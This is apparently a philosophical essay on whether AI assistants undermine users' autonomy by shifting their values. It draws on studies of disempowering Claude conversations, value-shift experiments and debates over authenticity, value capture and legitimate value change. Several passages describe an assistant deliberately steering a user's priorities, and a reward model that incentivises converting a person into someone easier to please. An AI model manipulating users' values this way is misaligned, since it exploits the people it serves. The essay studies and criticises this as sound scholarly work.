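Experiments can show what causes a change, but their participants usually have conversations they wouldn't otherwise have had. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Its definition of a value is close to the one used for Lena's case.

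Sharma and colleagues define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less authentic or her actions less in line with her values. Because transcripts rarely show what a person's own values are, the researchers mainly looked for the potential for each harm. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, for example when Claude confirms her delusion, her value judgements, when she hands moral judgements over to Claude, or her actions, when she lets it make decisions or write messages that ought to express her values.

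Claude models rated the conversations on a scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements was rarer, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, between 10,000 and 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorting value judgements.

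The rate also depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those about software development. Lena talks to her assistant about rotas and recipes, but also about awkward colleagues and whether to apply for a more senior post, so an average across all conversations would probably understate her risk.

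When users left value judgements to Claude, they typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was being manipulative, and Claude gave a firm verdict. Users nearly always sought the verdict themselves and rarely argued with it. It is often unclear from a transcript whether they treated the verdict as one opinion among several or as final.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and went on believing them. The researchers found no case in this sample in which a user's value judgements had become distorted.

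That last result offers limited reassurance because the search relied largely on users recognising the harm, for example by expressing regret in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed completely would see no harm to report, so the method is least likely to detect the most thorough influence. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point, comparing such people to those who gradually lose themselves in a relationship and recognise it only years later.

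Users seem to like many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues worry about. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average. But conversations with signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted received one far less often. People may enjoy getting a clear answer and object only when they notice that it has misled them. The ratings don't prove that users prefer to hand over their judgement, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked them to think for themselves.

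If a company trained its assistant on such ratings alone, it might reward the assistant for encouraging users to hand over their judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and provides a reward during training. They used 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies the model scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

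The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. Changes in Claude, in how openly people talk to it, or in which users rate conversations might explain it, but Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which.

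Anthropic supplied the data for the study by Sharma and colleagues, two of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and its models did most of the classifying. The researchers published their prompts so that others can repeat the analysis on other assistants. When they compared the models' ratings with human ones, over 95 per cent were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, although the difference between them determines whether a conversation counts towards many of the results.

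The method also examines each conversation separately, so it can't detect a change that happens over months. If applied to Lena's 300 conversations, it would probably find little to flag in "optimised steering" or "unaimed lean", because she never asks the assistant to decide what matters or expresses regret in either case. It would be more likely to flag "request", where she openly asks for help in changing her priorities, even though her asking is the best reason to regard the change as her own.

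### Short experiments in steering, long experiments without it

The experiments that deliberately changed people's judgements lasted minutes or hours, while those that followed people for weeks mostly asked how they felt. The null results on loneliness are weak evidence about whether people's values stay the same, because someone can start to rank her career above her family without becoming more or less lonely.

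The combined effect of repeated conversations is also unknown. In the Hong Kong experiment, one conversation lowered the average harsh rating by about half a point. A second conversation about the same case might lower it by another half point, or it might do nothing because the chatbot had already used its best arguments. It might also backfire if the participant realised that the chatbot always took the same side. These possibilities imply very different results after 300 conversations, and an experiment with one conversation per case can't distinguish between them.

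In the steering experiments with known designs, the researchers also chose the direction in advance, whereas the assistant in "optimised steering" has to learn what moves Lena. That could make it less persuasive than a chatbot explicitly instructed to persuade. But it has ten months to learn, and it can change the subject whenever she starts to resist.

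## Value change that nobody intends or notices

In "unaimed lean", nobody is trying to change what Lena cares about, and she may not notice that it is changing. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of this kind can still cost a person her autonomy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Using AI systems can shift a person's values.
2. She may be unable to become aware of the shift.
3. If she can't become aware of it, she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity.
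4. A shift that she can't judge in this way is inauthentic.

They add that such shifts can accumulate over years of use, even when they are in tension with a person's core values.

### From biased answers to changed values

Buijsman and colleagues present the claim about values as a hypothesis, and their evidence for the first step is indirect. It includes the experiment in which people kept making an AI's errors in classifying tissue images after they stopped using it, and the one in which a slanted writing assistant shifted people's opinions about social media. But errors and opinions aren't values, and the first experiment included only one task without the AI. Buijsman and colleagues expect such effects to last because people tend to consult AI when they are curious and unsure, and beliefs formed at such moments can be hard to change.

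Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly in a newer experiment, *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Each participant considered three dilemmas and, after each one, filled in a standard questionnaire about what mattered to them. For the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending an action or advocating any value. The others read a fixed set of considerations generated by the same models.

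People who had talked with a model put more weight on personal values, relative to social ones, than people who had only read the text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect. It came mainly from values such as achievement and power, and all three models shifted people's values in much the same direction. Participants' ratings of the model did not predict how far their values shifted. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

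This shift is close to "unaimed lean", since nobody told the models to push people in any direction. It is not evidence of a lasting change. Rahman and colleagues think the conversations changed only the priorities active while a person makes a particular judgement, not her settled hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years.

A temporary effect could still matter to Lena, because she talks to her assistant when she has something to decide. If each conversation makes promotion look more important for an hour, and she chooses her shifts within that hour, she will take more shifts without any change in her settled ranking. A year of such choices might change the ranking too, as she got used to life without rehearsals, though nobody has tested whether this happens.

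### What a person must be able to notice

The condition in the second step is that a person be "in principle able to become aware" of the shift. How demanding this is depends on how much help she is allowed.

If a person can have any help in noticing a change, almost every change passes the test. A researcher could show Lena how her messages changed between January and October. Even Beth could find out what the dean's brainwashers did to her. But if a person had to notice the change unaided while it was happening, most ordinary changes would fail. A woman who shares an office with a blunt colleague for five years may come to prefer frankness to tact without noticing, and it would be odd to conclude from this that her frankness isn't her own.

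It seems better to ask whether a person could notice the change by means she has and might reasonably use, such as a diary, an old friend or an evening spent thinking about the past year. Parents who mark a child's height on a door frame can see growth they never saw on any single day. The accumulation that worries Buijsman and colleagues can therefore make a shift easier to notice, if she has something fixed to compare herself with.

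Memory may not be fixed enough to reveal that a person's values have changed. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in which people picked the most attractive face from a set, and the researchers then handed them one they hadn't picked. Most didn't notice, and explained a choice they had never made. Lena might likewise say, quite sincerely, that she always wanted the senior post, so the choir's attendance list would be a better guide to what she used to value.

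On this middle reading, the evidence for the second step is thin. The experiments showed that people did not notice an influence, but not that they were unable to. Buijsman and colleagues report that in the writing experiment, 10 per cent of participants detected the assistant's bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30 per cent did when it contradicted that opinion. So some people could notice the bias, though it is apparently easier to miss when it agrees with what they already think.

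Those figures also concern the assistant's bias, which a person can miss even when she knows her own views have changed. Lena may know that she cares more about promotion than she did last year without realising that the assistant had anything to do with it. The condition covers only the shift, so she meets it in both "unaimed lean" and "optimised steering".

Buijsman and colleagues could also require awareness of the cause. But few people know what caused most of their values, so a strict version would disqualify nearly all of them. A moderate version would require only that a person be able to discover any cause that would change her mind about the value if she knew of it. This is close to Christman's condition, which requires that she could live with the value while knowing its history, and it has the same problem, because the influence may already have changed how she would react.

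The same problem limits the third step. A person can't assess a change she can't detect, and detecting it does little to help if her practical identity has shifted too. The test therefore works best for changes to the less central parts of a person's outlook.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a shift can fit someone's identity even if she can't judge whether it does. Suppose a father becomes a little more patient with his children each year. He has forgotten how short-tempered he used to be, and nobody is left to remind him. His patience may fit everything else he cares about, and it is hard to believe that it isn't his own just because he can no longer discover that he changed.

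He has lost some control over his values, because he would have been no better able to notice if he had been growing colder instead. That is a real loss even though the change happened to be good. The argument supports this conclusion, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that every undetectable shift is inauthentic.

### Aboodi's objections

*Inauthentic Value Shifts Induced by AI Decision-Support? A WEIRD Concern* (2025), by the philosopher Ron Aboodi, criticises the argument. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. According to a reply by Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026), Aboodi holds that these shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them but are not a problem in themselves, and that concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures.

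The original paper gave some grounds for the objection about manipulation by describing these shifts as often being a kind of manipulation that extends beyond single actions. The reply, subtitled *More than Manipulation*, maintains that designers of AI systems need to take the problem of alienation from one's identity into account.

There is a good case for Aboodi's view. Suppose Lena had moved to a department full of ambitious pharmacists and picked up their ambition over ten months without noticing. Most people would consider this an ordinary change and wouldn't look for a remedy. If nobody manipulates her in "unaimed lean" either, it isn't obvious why the assistant's effect on her should be worse than her colleagues'.

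By contrast, Natalie seems to have lost her autonomy because of a storm, without any manipulator. But her change was sudden and total, so her case doesn't show that a slow, partial change also takes away autonomy.

Aboodi's own account of manipulation may help to settle this. In "Manipulation, Disrespecting Autonomy, and Deliberative Projects" (2023), Aboodi and Shlomo Cohen argue that a manipulator disrespects a person's deliberative project, meaning her continuing efforts to manage her conduct by committing to ideals, policies, plans and goals. Lena's policy of giving her choir extra weight was part of such a project. If the project matters enough that interfering with it is wrong, then unintended damage to it also looks like a loss.

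Aboodi could answer that disrespect and damage are different. A stranger who walks into someone's house wrongs the owner even if he touches nothing, whereas the wind wrongs nobody by blowing the door open. That is true, but the owner still has a reason to fix the latch. Similarly, a slant that nobody intended may leave Lena with nobody to blame and still give the company a reason to correct it once it finds out. Buijsman and colleagues seem to be right on this point, provided the slant has made it harder for her to manage her own conduct. If it has only given her a new enthusiasm that she can still examine and drop, Aboodi's comparison with ambitious colleagues holds.

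Because leading language models lean towards American norms, Buijsman and colleagues think that people from other backgrounds are at particular risk of acquiring values that don't fit who they are. Aboodi's objection about culture implies that the ideal by which these people count as harmed is itself WEIRD.

A man might believe that supporting his parents comes before his career, then drift away from this belief during a year of advice from an assistant that assumes careers come first. If he learned of the drift, he might be horrified that he had neglected his parents, but not care whether his values express his identity. Aboodi is right that we shouldn't attribute a concern with authenticity to him. Even so, he would want to be able to notice the drift. The idea of a practical identity also applies to people who aren't individualists, because a person's central commitments can be duties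 to others.

The two objections are also in some tension. If manipulation is wrong because it disrespects autonomy, and only WEIRD cultures care about autonomy, it is unclear why manipulation should make a value shift objectionable in other cultures. Aboodi would need another reason to condemn manipulation there, such as deceit or harm.

Aboodi is still wary of AI advice. Another paper, "Facing the Dangerous Potential of Outsourcing Critical Thinking to Artificial Intelligence" (2025), argues on the basis of outcomes alone that people should be taught to think critically about AI. Even an adviser with a perfect record might mislead us when the stakes are high, and we could hardly ever justify ignoring that possibility. This gives even someone who puts no value on authenticity a reason to want people to be able to question what they are told.

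### Parents, friends, books and advertisements

A more general argument, which one can call the parity objection, supports Aboodi's position. Everyone's values come largely from influences that they neither chose nor noticed. Parents teach children what to admire before the children can question it, and friends, novels and advertisements go on shaping people's values for life. If unnoticed influence destroys autonomy, nobody has ever been autonomous and AI has nothing to take away. If it doesn't, an assistant that influences people in the same way does no damage either. The assistant may even compare well with the older influences, since it can present both sides of a question and users can delete it, whereas children can't opt out of their parents' influence.

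Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of autonomy free from all outside influence "a philosophical fantasy" and described autonomy as a continuing process. So influence itself cannot be the problem. But autonomy is a matter of degree, not all or nothing as the objection implies. Some parents and schools leave people less able to question what they learned, and we can say so without denying that most adults govern themselves. The fact that some parents and schools do this would not excuse an AI system that did the same.

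So the objection succeeds only if the assistant's influence resembles older, harmless kinds in relevant ways. Critics usually point to some combination of five differences.

**Fit to the individual.** As the case of optimised steering showed, tailoring influence to a person threatens autonomy when a system uses it to find whatever gets past their judgement. The effect is milder when the system isn't searching for this. An assistant that had learned Lena's vocabulary might express its slant in her own terms, for example by calling a course "another way of looking after patients", and she would then be less likely to recognise that the slant came from outside.

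**Constant presence.** In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* (2023), the philosopher Regina Rini predicts that chatbots will take up a growing share of our conversations and that, having learned from human talk, they will train us in turn. Their constant presence matters because it displaces other conversations. Presence alone can't be the problem, since small children hear their parents even more constantly. Suppose Lena discusses her plans with five people a week, whose slants are −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, where −2 is strongly for home life and +2 is strongly for work. The average is zero. If an assistant with a slant of +1 replaces four of those conversations and leaves only the neutral friend, the average becomes 0.8, although the assistant is less one-sided than two of the people it replaced. Lena also encounters fewer disagreements that would prompt her to think again, which bears on her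 autonomy.

**One-sidedness.** Marta is far more one-sided about the choir than the assistant is about careers, but Lena knows that the choir is short of altos and can allow for Marta's bias. Rahman and colleagues raise the possibility that an assistant told to present both sides may look neutral while giving one side more attention. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people see chatbots' grasp of their values, makes a related reply to the parity objection. It argues that we evolved to detect the motives of people who manipulate us, such as a desire for status, affection or resources, whereas an AI seems human enough to engage our social instincts without giving us the usual clues. This is persuasive when AI is compared with adult friends, but less so when it is compared with the culture a person grew up in, whose slant can be as hard to see as any assistant's.

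The same study adds that an AI risks nothing in the exchange, so the mutual vulnerability that keeps people accountable is missing. This seems to be more a reason to be cautious about trusting the AI than a reason to think it reduces autonomy. A novelist who died a century ago also risks nothing, yet her book can change a reader's values without making them any less the reader's own.

An assistant's commercial purpose affects a user's autonomy only indirectly, by giving the seller a motive to renew the pressure on the user when it stops working. If a charity and a company built assistants with exactly the same slant, Lena would be equally able to examine her ambition after ten months with either. The purpose does matter for deciding whether she was exploited and who is to blame.

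**The same slant for millions.** USC Dornsife describes the work of researchers who warn of a loop in which people rely on AI outputs, those outputs become part of shared knowledge, and developers train the next systems on them. Over time this could narrow the range of ideas and traditions that people encounter, which would harm society even if each person remained fully able to judge for herself. Lena's control over her values doesn't directly depend on how many other people use the assistant, but their use can affect her indirectly. If Marta and Lena's family have spent the year talking to the same assistant, they may have drifted with her, and she can no longer use them to measure how far she has moved.

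Of these differences, the ones that most directly affect autonomy leave a person without an independent point of comparison. None of them is unique to AI, since the influence of a closed religious community can also be constant, one-sided and shared by everyone its members know. No one has shown that a conversation with an AI changes people's values more than a similar conversation with a person. Rahman and colleagues compared talking to a model with reading a text, so a human thinking partner might have had the same effect.

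### Value capture

Another answer to the parity objection concerns what people do with a value once they have it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear count of their steps but no equally clear score for an evening with a friend.

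Value capture occurs when a person with rich, subtle or still unformed values encounters an explicit, usually simplified version of some value in her surroundings, and that version comes to dominate her reasoning unchanged. Nguyen's main example is the ranking of American law schools by *US News and World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that applicants used to compare schools with different missions, which made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the rankings appeared, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

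People often agree to this. Many buy a Fitbit because the score will motivate them, and a shared measure also makes it easy to explain themselves to others. But in Nguyen's account, people who take their values "off the rack" give up a central part of self-government, the continuing work of deciding exactly what they value and adjusting it in the light of experience.

The definition leaves out values that a person takes from her family, culture or religion and adapts to her own life. It also leaves out measures that she keeps under control. Someone who wants to feel less stiff after years at a laptop can count steps for three months, then ask whether she feels better and try something else if she doesn't. An inherited value needn't be a problem, but it becomes one when a person takes it on without fitting it to her own life. This applies to older influences as well as AI, because a man can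 adopt his father's idea of success unchanged.

Value capture also shows a limit of the awareness condition. People can be aware of a new standard and still stop checking it against anything else, as John and Shelley did when they counted their steps.

Whether assistants capture values in this way depends on how they turn a vague wish into a plan. *Supporting The Many Lives of Personal Data with Rebite* (2026) describes a food journal in which users pick a goal in everyday language and a language model helps translate it into things to measure. The designers matched 19 goals with 67 nutritional measures. The goal "lose weight", for example, gives priority to calories, protein and fibre, with a direction and a starting threshold for each. A buttery lunch with a grandmother will score badly, and none of the measures records who the user ate with.

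But the design also gives users some protection. They can inspect, change or remove the measures, and they can switch goals. When switching makes the same lunch go from good to bad, they can see how much the measure affects the rating. Whether this is capture or controlled use depends on whether they keep adjusting the settings or accept the defaults after the first week.

A conversational assistant needs to simplify less than a step counter does, because it can discuss friendship or conscience in as much detail as the user likes. Still, a plan needs definite goals. If Lena says she wants to do better by her patients, the assistant might propose two certificates, a mentoring scheme and a date for applying for the senior post. These are all sensible goals that she can tick off, but they don't include noticing that a frightened patient has misunderstood his dose.

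Nguyen calls one form of this "application capture". The person still describes her values as she always did, but she now uses an outside measure to decide what counts as living up to them. Lena might go on saying for months that her patients come first while judging each week by her progress through the list. Application capture could come before a change in how she ranks her values, and she would be unlikely to notice the capture because she would still give the same answer if asked what matters to her.

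A disclaimer about a ranking's limits might not stop people from pursuing a higher rank. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report explaining how crude it was. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, although a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

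### Lena and the unaimed lean

In "unaimed lean", Lena can easily tell that her priorities have changed, but finding out why is much harder because the slant is in the assistant's assumptions.

This doesn't make Lena's ambition inauthentic. Colleagues with the same outlook could have changed her just as much, and we would need some further reason to call the result foreign to her. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to count a user's value judgements as distorted if the AI had shifted them in a way that the user did not endorse or that conflicted with the user's authentic values. The instructions also noted that people naturally refine their values through dialogue. Lena endorses her ambition, so by this standard only a conflict with her authentic values could count against it, and transcripts rarely show what those values are.

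It is easier to say whether she has lost control. She can correct for a slant without knowing that it exists if she still argues with Marta, has friends who don't use the assistant, and sometimes asks whether her list of certificates is making her a better pharmacist. The same slant would do far more damage if she discussed how to spend her time only with the assistant and had adopted its idea of progress unchanged. She would then have lost much of her control over this value, even though nobody had manipulated her and the ambition might suit her.

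## When a change of values is legitimate

Control over one's values includes the ability to revise them for good reasons, so a person whose values could never change would already have lost some of that control. Keeping her values as they are would therefore be a poor way to protect her from losing control to an assistant. A woman who at fifty still ranked everything as she had at nineteen, whatever had happened to her since, would resemble the pupil whose education left her unable to question her attitudes.

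Values also change over an ordinary life without anything going wrong. For example, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people care more about meaningful relationships and emotional stability as they get older. An assistant that held a young user to her initial priorities for forty years would also be interfering with her.

Sometimes a person's deepest values stay fixed, and she only finds new ways to serve them. A man who takes up gardening at sixty, for example, may always have valued beauty. But if "beauty" can mean whatever he comes to love, we learn very little from the claim that his deepest values never change.

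So some changes of value must be compatible with governing oneself. A change is legitimate in this sense if the way it happened did not undermine the person's autonomy, whether or not the new value is good.

### Working towards a value

A retired engineer starts reading poetry because he suspects he is missing something. He finds most of it dull. If a friend asks why he keeps reading, he can say that his late wife loved it, but he also hopes to find a better reason that he can't yet state.

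Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, calls such a person an aspirant. He acts for a "proleptic" reason, which he partly understands now but will fully understand only if he becomes the person he is trying to be.

Callard argues that endorsement can't explain how someone comes to value something new, such as poetry. If they assess poetry by their present values, they can conclude at most that they ought to value it, which is different from valuing it. Deliberate self-improvement doesn't explain it either, because it serves a value the person already has. Someone who joins a gym to acquire a taste for exercise, for example, already values health. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, they have only worked out what they were already committed to. If it doesn't, acquiring it doesn't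 seem to be their own doing.

Callard makes the later self the standard. The engineer's present desires cause his efforts in the ordinary way, but the success of those efforts depends on how close they bring him to being someone who really appreciates poetry. He can therefore work to acquire a value that his old values didn't contain.

This gives the later self a lot of authority, and people can aspire to things that turn out to be hollow. But Callard also requires the aspirant to do the work herself, though teachers, parents and lovers can help. This requirement is a useful test for an assistant. Suggesting a poem and asking the engineer what he noticed helps him do the work, but praising poetry every evening until he feels ashamed of disliking it does not.

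### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned without having them, and also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and an imaginary offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted the offer say it is wonderful, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. Before accepting, a person can't know what that life would be like for her, and afterwards she would judge it by values she lacks now. Paul suggests she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become.

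The engineer can stop after a month of poetry if he gets nothing from it. Parenthood allows no such trial, yet we usually accept it as a legitimate source of new values, so a change need not be reversible to be legitimate. It matters more that the person entered into it freely and can still think about how it has affected her.

### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting her wants to what she can get. The fox feels less frustrated without having learned anything about the grapes.

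Elster objects to the process by which the fox's wish to escape frustration changes his preference without his noticing. He distinguishes this from the deliberate character planning of a Stoic who trains himself to want less, even though the Stoic may end up with equally modest desires.

The fox's lack of options does not by itself make his change of values illegitimate, because adjusting to limits is often sensible. A dancer who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess need not be deceiving herself. Donald Bruckner argues in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that many such preferences are rational, and he distinguishes the good ones by whether the person endorses them. This test again faces the problem of manufactured endorsement, because the fox may fully endorse his contempt for grapes.

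Others look at the content of the preference. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) defends a list of capabilities that everyone should have, partly because women who have gone without education or safety may come to be content without them. This argument is persuasive for severe deprivation, but it doesn't help much with Lena's case, since both promotion and a choir are decent things to care about.

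The process by which someone's values changed therefore seems to be the best guide to whether the change is legitimate, though a change in their options can help reveal that process. Elster points out that a preference that only follows what is available tends to reverse when the options change, while one based on experience usually doesn't. Suppose that after missing several rehearsals, Lena starts saying the choir was never much good. If the hospital then frees her Tuesday evenings and her admiration returns within a fortnight, her low opinion was probably sour grapes. If she goes back, enjoys the singing and would still rather prepare for her interview, she has more likely changed for a reason.

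An assistant could cause this kind of adaptation without arguing for anything. If it filled her calendar so that she could never attend rehearsals, she might stop wanting to go, to spare herself the regret.

### The benchmark problem

A change of values also changes the standard by which the person judges it. Suppose Lena's ten months run from January to October. In January she would have judged her October life by her family and her choir and thought it was poor, but in October she thinks it is good.

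Lena cannot reliably judge the change in her values either before or after it happens, as the discussion of Christman's test showed. In January she would reject much ordinary growth, and by October she might approve of anything that had changed her thoroughly enough.

A mixture of the two may look fairer. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew uses the example of deciding whether to adopt a child and proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. In his 2019 book of the same name, he recommends choosing by a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and future selves.

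As a simplified example with two selves, suppose that if Lena keeps her old ranking, she rates her life at 7 in both January and October. If she becomes ambitious, January Lena rates that life at 4 and October Lena rates it at 9. With equal weights, the ambitious life scores (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5, which is less than 7, so she should keep her old ranking. If January Lena gets a third of the weight, the ambitious life scores about 7.3, which is more than 7, so she should change.

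The result depends on both the weights and how strongly the later self feels. If the assistant made October Lena so keen on her new life that she rated it at 12, the ambitious life would score 8 even with equal weights. More thorough influence would then help to justify the change it produced. This makes the method a poor test of legitimacy, though it isn't a decisive objection to Pettigrew, who is asking how to choose wisely.

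### Lang's anchoring problem

Anyone who designs a personalised adviser has to answer the benchmark question. Lang imagines a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser mentions her ideal of not eating meat, and she replies that this isn't her ideal. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the ideal and be making excuses.

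If the adviser sticks to its old record, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it may hold her to an ideal she has outgrown. If it accepts whatever she says now, which he calls chasing the horizon, it may indulge every lapse. Her own words help only a little. Saying she "never" held an ideal suggests a mistake in the record, and saying she "no longer" holds it suggests a real change, but she could say either as an excuse.

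Lang uses Callard's account of weakness of will to tell lapses from real changes in values. On this account, a weak-willed person endorses a dominant outlook on reflection but acts on a reason that comes from a subordinate one. Lang thinks the adviser should support the dominant outlook by default, but the subordinate one may be a new value taking shape. For example, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but helps him anyway. An adviser that supported Huck's dominant outlook would have made him a worse person.

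Lang argues that the user and the adviser should reason about the change together. If the user feels she has betrayed herself, that suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from her old ideal suggests a real change. The adviser should ask for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, and should leave its record of her values unchanged when the evidence is unclear. The user has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves.

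This method works worst for slow changes. If the adviser compared Lena each week with the week before, no single step would look sudden enough to question. To notice a slow change, it would need a record from months earlier, made before the assistant had much influence on her. If that record were never updated, the adviser would keep steering her towards an ideal she says she has given up, which isn't neutral either. This problem is separate from the worry about who controls the adviser.

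Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the risk of dropping anchor. In their model, simulated people adjust their values to a changing society, while each person's assistant pulls them back towards its slowly updated record of what they valued before. For one person facing steady change, the long-run gap between her values and those that suit her society is

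(α + λ) ÷ (λ × *w*) × *v*,

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, *w* is how fast the person learns from her surroundings and *v* is the speed of social change. With the default settings of their simulations, the gap is 0.04 without any pull from the assistant and 0.08 with it. If the pull were five times as strong, the gap would be 0.24.

The model assumes the pull towards the past, so it can show how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is. It also treats fitting in with society as success, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. A large gap would be welcome if a society were becoming crueller.

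### Eight ways to score a changing person

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which self an AI system should serve when its actions can change the person. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ at each step, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action at that step can change both her situation and her state. Each state has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, which assigns an action the rating that a person in that state would give it. The system tries to maximise the total of these ratings, so its designers must decide which state's ratings to add up.

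In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first at −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at the time, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards. It will therefore convert him, even though he would have hated the idea beforehand. The same incentive drove the steering in the calculation about Lena's 300 conversations.

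Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in old values or make her later self miserable |
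| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how her values develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for one step only | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
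| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider correct | Requires someone to decide which self that is |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A system that optimizes initial reward serves only a person's first values, even after those values change. This problem is perhaps the least obvious, since such a system seems to have no incentive to change the person's values. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

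They conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are very simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes that designers know every reward function and what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Real designers know much less, which makes the problem worse.

The formal model also leaves out details that affect whether a change of values is legitimate. Suppose we replace the conspiracy theories with piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can change our judgement of identical mathematics. If so, we can't judge whether a change was legitimate from ratings of the outcome alone.

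They suggest that letting people rate changes from one state to another may help. Lena could then say she would accept becoming ambitious if good reasons persuaded her, but not if constant remarks wore her down.

Later work has tried to add such conditions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow a change in someone's moral preferences when the change reflects their well-formed judgement, and might ignore one that arises because they have stopped considering all the information. Kanwal and Tran, who think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, propose limits on how a system may change a person. These include limits on how much conflict it may cause between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, and on how dissatisfied she may be, at the end, with how things went.

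Both limits have weaknesses. Callard's aspirant feels torn between her old outlook and the one she is trying to acquire, so a strict limit on inner conflict would discourage aspiration. The final self's satisfaction is easiest to secure by changing the person completely. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, and those would have to provide most of the protection here.

### Ammann's criteria

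According to the series of posts that includes Nora Ammann's *Premise one* (2023), AI systems can cause illegitimate changes of value and also prevent legitimate ones. For example, an assistant that recommends hobbies to fit a person's existing tastes may keep them from ever discovering new ones.

Ammann judges a change of values by how it happened, not by whether the new value is good. Her provisional criterion is how far people determined the process themselves, including whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system starts showing videos about it, and is obsessed a few weeks later.

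Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is in between. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and the platform may encourage compulsive viewing, but the platform doesn't coerce anyone as the cult does. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some cases will remain unclear.

This largely avoids the benchmark problem, since we don't have to decide which of Elsa's selves was right about jazz to ask whether she could have stopped. But being able to stop isn't enough, because Finley can close the app at any time and may still never think of doing so. The criterion works better if it requires that the person could recognise a reason to stop and act on it, which makes it very close to control over one's values.

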